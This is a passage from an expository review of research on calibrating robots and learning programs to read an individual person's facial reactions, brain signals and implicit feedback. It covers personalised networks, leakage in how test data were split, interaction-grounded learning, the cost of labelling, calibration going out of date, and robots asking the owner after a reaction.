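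Rudovic, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *Personalized Machine Learning for Robot Perception of Affect and Engagement*, tested a neural network built on a similar principle. They studied 35 autistic children, 17 in Japan and 18 in Serbia, each during a 25-minute therapy session with a small humanoid robot. Cameras and a microphone recorded the sessions, and a wristband measured each child's heart rate, sweating and temperature. Five trained coders watched the recordings and rated each child's valence, arousal (how excited the child seemed) and engagement.

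The researchers first trained a network on data from all the children. They then copied some of its layers for each country, each sex and finally each child, and adjusted each copy using only data from the children it applied to. The table shows how well the estimates agreed with the coders on data held back from training. A score of 1 is perfect agreement.

| What the network estimated | Shared network | Personalised network | Children with a significant improvement |
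|---|---|---|---|
| Valence | .47 | .52 | 24 of 35 |
| Arousal | .57 | .60 | 23 of 35 |
| Engagement | .60 | .65 | 31 of 35 |

Most children benefited, but the average gains were small and some children's results got worse. The network did badly with the two Japanese girls because it had only their recordings for adjusting the layer for Japanese girls. Personalisation also made little difference for the children on whom the shared network had done worst. Rudovic and colleagues think these children expressed themselves in such different ways that the network needed more data from each of them. If so, calibration may require the most labels from the people who need it most.

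The labelling also took a lot of work. The researchers trained the network and chose its settings using 60% of each child's data, about 15 minutes of a session that five observers had rated continuously. The observers' agreement with each other on valence was only .53. If they misread a child, personalisation would have trained the network to make the same mistake about that child.

### Who is in the test data

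Some more recent results look much better. In *Training Models to Detect Successive Robot Errors from Human Reactions*, Liu, Parreira and Ju (2025) trained a separate program for each of 26 people, using recordings of them talking to a robot that failed three times in a row. The best type of program could tell from a person's face whether the robot had made an error yet, with an average accuracy of 93.5%.

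Liu and colleagues point out that this figure doesn't show how well a program would work on strangers, because they never tested one on a person it hadn't been trained on. It may not show how well a program would work on the same person on another day either. The researchers shuffled each person's data at random before setting aside 20% for the test and a tenth of the rest for validation, which left 72% for training. If they shuffled individual frames, as their description suggests, the chance that at least one of a test frame's two neighbours was in the training data is 1 − 0.28², or 92%. A face barely changes from one frame to the next, so a program could do well by recognising frames nearly identical to those it was trained on.

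The labels make this worse because every frame before the first error counted as "no error" and every frame after it as "error", so the program was also learning to tell the beginning of a recording from the rest. If a participant slouched as the conversation went on, or the sun went behind a cloud, that would have helped the program tell the labels apart without revealing anything about the participant's opinion of the robot.

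In a harder test in the same paper, programs trained on neutral frames and reactions to the first error were tested on other neutral frames and reactions to the second and third errors. Average accuracy fell to 74%, with a standard deviation between people of about 15 percentage points. This result is probably a better guide to how well a calibrated decoder could do later in the same conversation, though the test was still limited to a single conversation.

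Each way of dividing the data answers a different question.

| Training data | Test data | What a good score shows |
|---|---|---|
| Random frames from a person's recording | The other frames from that recording | The program recognises moments like those it has seen |
| A person's first session | Her later sessions | The calibration lasts |
| Other people | A new person | The program works without calibration |
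| Other people and a few of a new person's labelled reactions | Her later reactions | A few labels are enough to calibrate it |

Testing a program on people whose data helped train it can be reasonable. A robot with one owner only has to read that owner, and Rudovic and colleagues argue that fitting a known person closely is an advantage in a personalised system. But the test should then use a session recorded after the training data, and a program that scores well on familiar people may still be useless to a new buyer. Parreira and colleagues' mishap detector, for example, did much worse on new viewers than on those it was trained on.

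Some of the gain from tuning may come from fitting the model to the task rather than to the person, as with Stiber and colleagues' error detector. Researchers should check whether the same number of labels from somebody else would help as much.

### Working out the code from the task

A machine may be able to do without ratings if it has some information about what the person could want. In 2011, Lopes, Cederborg and Oudeyer published a method for learning a task and the meaning of feedback at the same time. *The Open Vault Challenge* (2019) demonstrated the idea by cracking a vault's code.

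Iturrate, Grizou and colleagues (2015), in *Exploiting Task Constraints for Self-Calibrated Brain-Machine Interface Control Using Error-Related Potentials*, tested calibration to the individual using brain signals. Eight people watched a cursor move around a grid of 25 squares. Each person knew which square was the goal, but the program controlling the cursor had no information about the goal. Electrodes on the scalp recorded the person's brain response to every move. On average, this response differs between right and wrong moves. The program had no examples of what either response looked like for that person.

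It solved this by treating every square as a possible goal. For each one, it worked out which of the cursor's past moves would have been right and labelled the recorded signals accordingly. It then tested the labels by predicting each signal from all the others. Under the true goal, the signals labelled "right" resemble each other and differ from those labelled "wrong", whereas a false goal mixes the two groups and makes the predictions poor.

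The first goal took 165 moves on average, and later ones took about 60, because by then the program had a good estimate of what the person's signals meant. Ordinary calibration would have taken about 202 moves before the search for the first goal could begin. In 500 moves, the cursor reached an average of 6.9 correct goals, compared with 4.0 in a simulation that used ordinary calibration. But it also went to an average of 1.5 wrong goals, or 18% of the total, compared with under 3% in the simulation.

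The method had the sign problem described in the previous section. If the goal is in one corner, a program that assumes the opposite corner will label many right moves wrong and wrong moves right, and the two groups of signals will be just as easy to separate. Iturrate and colleagues had two ways to tell which goal was correct. One of the cursor's actions was to signal that it had reached the goal, which is right in only one square. Brain signals after errors also have more power on average than those after correct moves. The strength of a facial reaction is less useful for this purpose, because people can react intensely to both very pleasant and very unpleasant things.

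An ordinary decoder trained on the true labels read these brain signals correctly about 68% of the time, close to the c of 0.65 used earlier for faces. The big difference is in v, because every move produced a signal, partly because the participants were concentrating on judging the cursor and had agreed not to move their eyes. If only one move in five had produced a usable response, the first goal might have taken around 800 moves. The program also relied on the person not changing her mind and on there being only 25 possible goals, whereas a household robot can rarely list everything its owner might want.

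### Interaction-grounded learning

Xie, Langford and colleagues (2021), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning*, proposed a more general method that doesn't need a list of goals. The program tries actions, records the person's feedback in whatever form it comes, and searches for a decoder and a way of behaving that fit together. Three assumptions replace the labels:

- The feedback contains some information about whether the action succeeded.
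- The feedback depends only on whether the action succeeded, and not on the situation or which action it was.
- Actions chosen at random mostly fail.

The third assumption is there to fix the sign. The program looks for the combination of behaviour and decoder with the highest value of

(V − V₀) × Δ,

where V is how often the behaviour succeeds, V₀ is how often random actions succeed, and Δ is the decoder's average score after successes minus its average score after failures. The program can't observe any of these separately, but the second assumption lets it estimate the product by comparing decoded scores for the chosen behaviour with those for random actions.

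If one action in ten is right, perfect behaviour with a perfect decoder gives a value of (1 − 0.1) × 1 = 0.9. A program that reads every reaction backwards and always fails also gets a positive value, because both factors are negative, but a smaller one, (0 − 0.1) × (−1) = 0.1. The program therefore learns the correct reading. With two actions, one of them right, both values are 0.5 and don't favour either reading. If an owner is happy with nine of ten shelves for her cups, the correct reading gets 0.1 and the backwards one gets 0.9, so the robot will learn to use the one shelf she dislikes.

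Xie and colleagues tested the method in a simulation without people. A program received images of handwritten digits and guessed which of the ten digits each one showed. After each guess, it received a picture of a handwritten 1 if it was right or a 0 if it was wrong, but it was not told what those pictures meant. After 60,000 examples, it identified 82% of digits correctly, compared with 86% for a program that was told whether each guess was right. The simulated feedback followed every guess and was never wrong, so it was much more dependable than a smile.

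The second assumption is also hard to satisfy with faces. If someone laughs when a robot drops a box but frowns when it puts one in the wrong place, her reaction depends on the type of failure. Xie, Saran and colleagues (2022), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning with Action-Inclusive Feedback*, showed that the earlier methods fail when the feedback also contains information about the action, and developed a method that can handle such feedback. But the new method assumes that everyone signals in the same way.

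*Personalized Reward Learning with Interaction-Grounded Learning (IGL)* (Maghakian, Panaganti and colleagues, 2022) describes a program that allows for differences in how people react. It uses a user's reaction to estimate which action it has just taken. If a music player chooses among ten styles at random, each has a 10% chance. Suppose one user's smiles mostly follow jazz, so a smile raises the probability of jazz to 60%. The method assumes that her reactions depend only on how she feels about the music, so when a reaction more than doubles the probability of a style, the program infers that she isn't indifferent to it. Here it infers that she either likes or dislikes jazz.

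In a simulation with 100 users, half of them used 100 signals in the opposite sense to the other half, and the program separated the two groups cleanly. In principle, it could therefore deal with someone who smiles at what she dislikes. But knowing that a user has strong feelings about jazz doesn't show whether she loves or hates it. The simpler version of the program treats all strong feelings as positive, and on data from an image recommendation service it produced about 34% more dislikes than the service's existing system. A better version distinguished satisfaction, indifference and dissatisfaction, and performed about as well as the existing system, but it needed a signal already known to be negative, such as a "dislike" click.

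Even the personalised method assumes that each user shows dissatisfaction in the same way whatever caused it. Maghakian and colleagues concede that this isn't always true, and that the problem can't be solved if there is no limit on how feedback can depend on the content. The comical drops are therefore still a problem.

Later work has mostly strengthened the theory. *Provably Efficient Interactive-Grounded Learning with Personalized Reward* (2024) claims the first mathematical guarantees for the personalised version. Zhang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Interaction-Grounded Learning for Contextual Markov Decision Processes with Personalized Feedback*, extended these guarantees to tasks with several steps, such as a conversation in which the user reacts only to the final answer. Under their guarantee, the average loss compared with the best possible behaviour shrinks roughly with the fourth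 root of the number of interactions, so halving it could take 16 times as many. They also show that when every action leads to the same result, reactions can't reveal whether that result is good or bad, and the designer has to specify which. Their experiments used a synthetic task and data on users' bookings. None of these methods has had a comparable trial on people's spontaneous facial reactions.

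### What the labels cost

Suppose a robot's owner labels events as good or bad so that the robot can learn whether her smiles mean approval. Each labelled event with a visible reaction counts as one vote for the usual reading or the reverse. If she follows her own pattern 65% of the time, a majority of 15 votes will give the wrong answer about 11% of the time. If she reacts visibly to 20% of events (v = 0.2), she has to label about 75 events to provide those 15 votes.

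| Consistency of her reactions (c) | Labelled visible reactions | Labelled events at v = 0.2 | Chance of the wrong sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.65 | 5 | 25 | 24% |
| 0.65 | 15 | 75 | 11% |
| 0.65 | 25 | 125 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 5 | 25 | 6% |
| 0.80 | 15 | 75 | 0.4% |

Simply counting votes, which gives an error rate of 11% even after 75 labels, may be worse than not calibrating at all. If nine people in ten smile mainly at what they like, a robot that assumes this about everyone will be wrong about 10% of its owners. The robot should combine the votes with what it knows about other people, and reverse its reading only if at least ten of the 15 votes favour the reverse. It would then be wrong about 5.5% of owners. About four in five of these errors would concern people with reversed reactions, because the robot would identify only 56% of these people.

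The owner could also skip calibration and have the robot learn directly from her labels. If each label is right 75% of the time, the robot needs about six on average to be 95% sure whether she likes a particular behaviour, so seventy-five labels would be enough for about 12 behaviours. Reading faces isn't worth the trouble for a robot that does only a dozen things, or for a visitor who uses it for an afternoon.

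Calibration is worthwhile when an owner uses the robot for a long time. From the labels she gives, the robot learns about the labelled events as well as her face. After that, it can learn from her reactions without any effort from her. If one label is worth about 14 unlabelled events, as estimated earlier, her face would provide as much information as another 75 labels after about 1,050 events, or ten or eleven days at 100 events a day. This assumes that the robot correctly distinguishes her approval from her disapproval and matches each reaction to the right event. For most owners, the benefit of calibration itself is smaller, because the robot would have learned something from their smiles without it.

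Calibration also helps when the robot takes on new tasks. Labels for laying the table are of little use for folding shirts, but a robot that has learned what its owner's frown means may be able to use it for both. In the brain-signal experiment, goals after the first took about 105 fewer moves, though all the goals were on the same grid. For faces, the best evidence of transfer is the taxi program's success with the recycling robot, but that success relied on averaging over many viewers.

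### When the calibration goes out of date

A person's reactions can change after a robot has learned to read them. In earlier work, Liu and colleagues found that a robot's first failure confused people, and that they became visibly frustrated as the failures continued, with raised eyebrows, pursed lips and impatient voices. A decoder trained only on the confusion would have to recognise the frustration minutes later. The *REACT* datasets suggest that people may also react less over longer periods. *Leveraging Implicit Human Feedback to Better Learn from Explicit Human Feedback* (Candon, 2024) cites the same data as evidence that the history of an interaction influences how people react to a robot.

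Mood is a problem even during calibration. If the owner labels all 15 reactions in one evening and their errors have an average correlation of 0.3, they are worth only about three independent reactions, and the chance of getting the sign wrong rises from 11% to roughly 28%. Spreading the labels over several weeks would help. They should also include reactions in the company she usually keeps, because a robot calibrated when she was alone may not account for her hiding her frowns from guests.

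A running average can follow slow changes without any new labels, but it can't be used to distinguish a change in expressivity from a change in opinion. If a robot starts doing its job badly and its owner frowns three times as often for a month, the average will gradually shift until frequent frowning counts as her normal behavior.

Occasional labels can separate the two, but slowly. An owner who labels one event in 50 provides two labels a day. Only one in five of these will come with a visible reaction, so collecting 15 labeled reactions takes more than five weeks, and the calibration would always be about a month behind. If the robot asked for those two daily labels only after seeing a reaction, it would have 15 in about a week.

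### Using a reaction to decide when to ask

A robot could also ask the person after a reaction instead of relying on a decoder to interpret it. Candon imagines a woman making pizza with a robot that starts chopping peppers too early. She frowns and glances at the "bad" button but doesn't press it because the mistake is small. The robot could treat the frown as a reason to ask her. *Towards Creating Better Interactive Agents* (Candon, 2023), an earlier proposal, suggests that the robot could ask whether its last action was unwanted, what it should have done instead, or why the action was wrong.

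The hypothetical robot from the first section, which makes 50 errors in 1,000 events, shows what this might achieve. Displeased looks follow 20 of the errors and 95 other events. If the robot treated every look as disapproval, it would learn the wrong lesson 95 times. If it asked a question after each look, it would find the 20 errors but ask 95 unnecessary questions. Asking 115 questions after randomly chosen events would find about six errors.

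Asking the owner also avoids the sign problem, provided that the robot asks when she smiles as well as when she frowns. If she laughs at a dropped box, the robot only has to detect her reaction, not work out whether she is pleased. Misreading her face then takes up a few seconds of her time but doesn't damage the reward model.

The answers would still be a biased sample. Errors make up 17% of the events the robot asks about but only 5% of all events, so it would underestimate how well it was doing unless it allowed for this. It would also never learn about the 30 errors that drew no look, and a reserved owner would get fewer questions than an expressive one who was equally annoyed. Asking a few questions at random moments would reduce both problems.

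Candon's proposals describe plans but report no trial of them. Her group has tested a simpler prompt, in which a robot reminded people to give feedback. People responded faster and more often when the reminder came before a change in the robot's behaviour than after it. A trial of prompts based on reactions would also need to measure how people feel about the questions. At 100 events a day, the invented robot would interrupt its owner 11 or 12 times, usually for no reason, and she might start frowning at the questions themselves.
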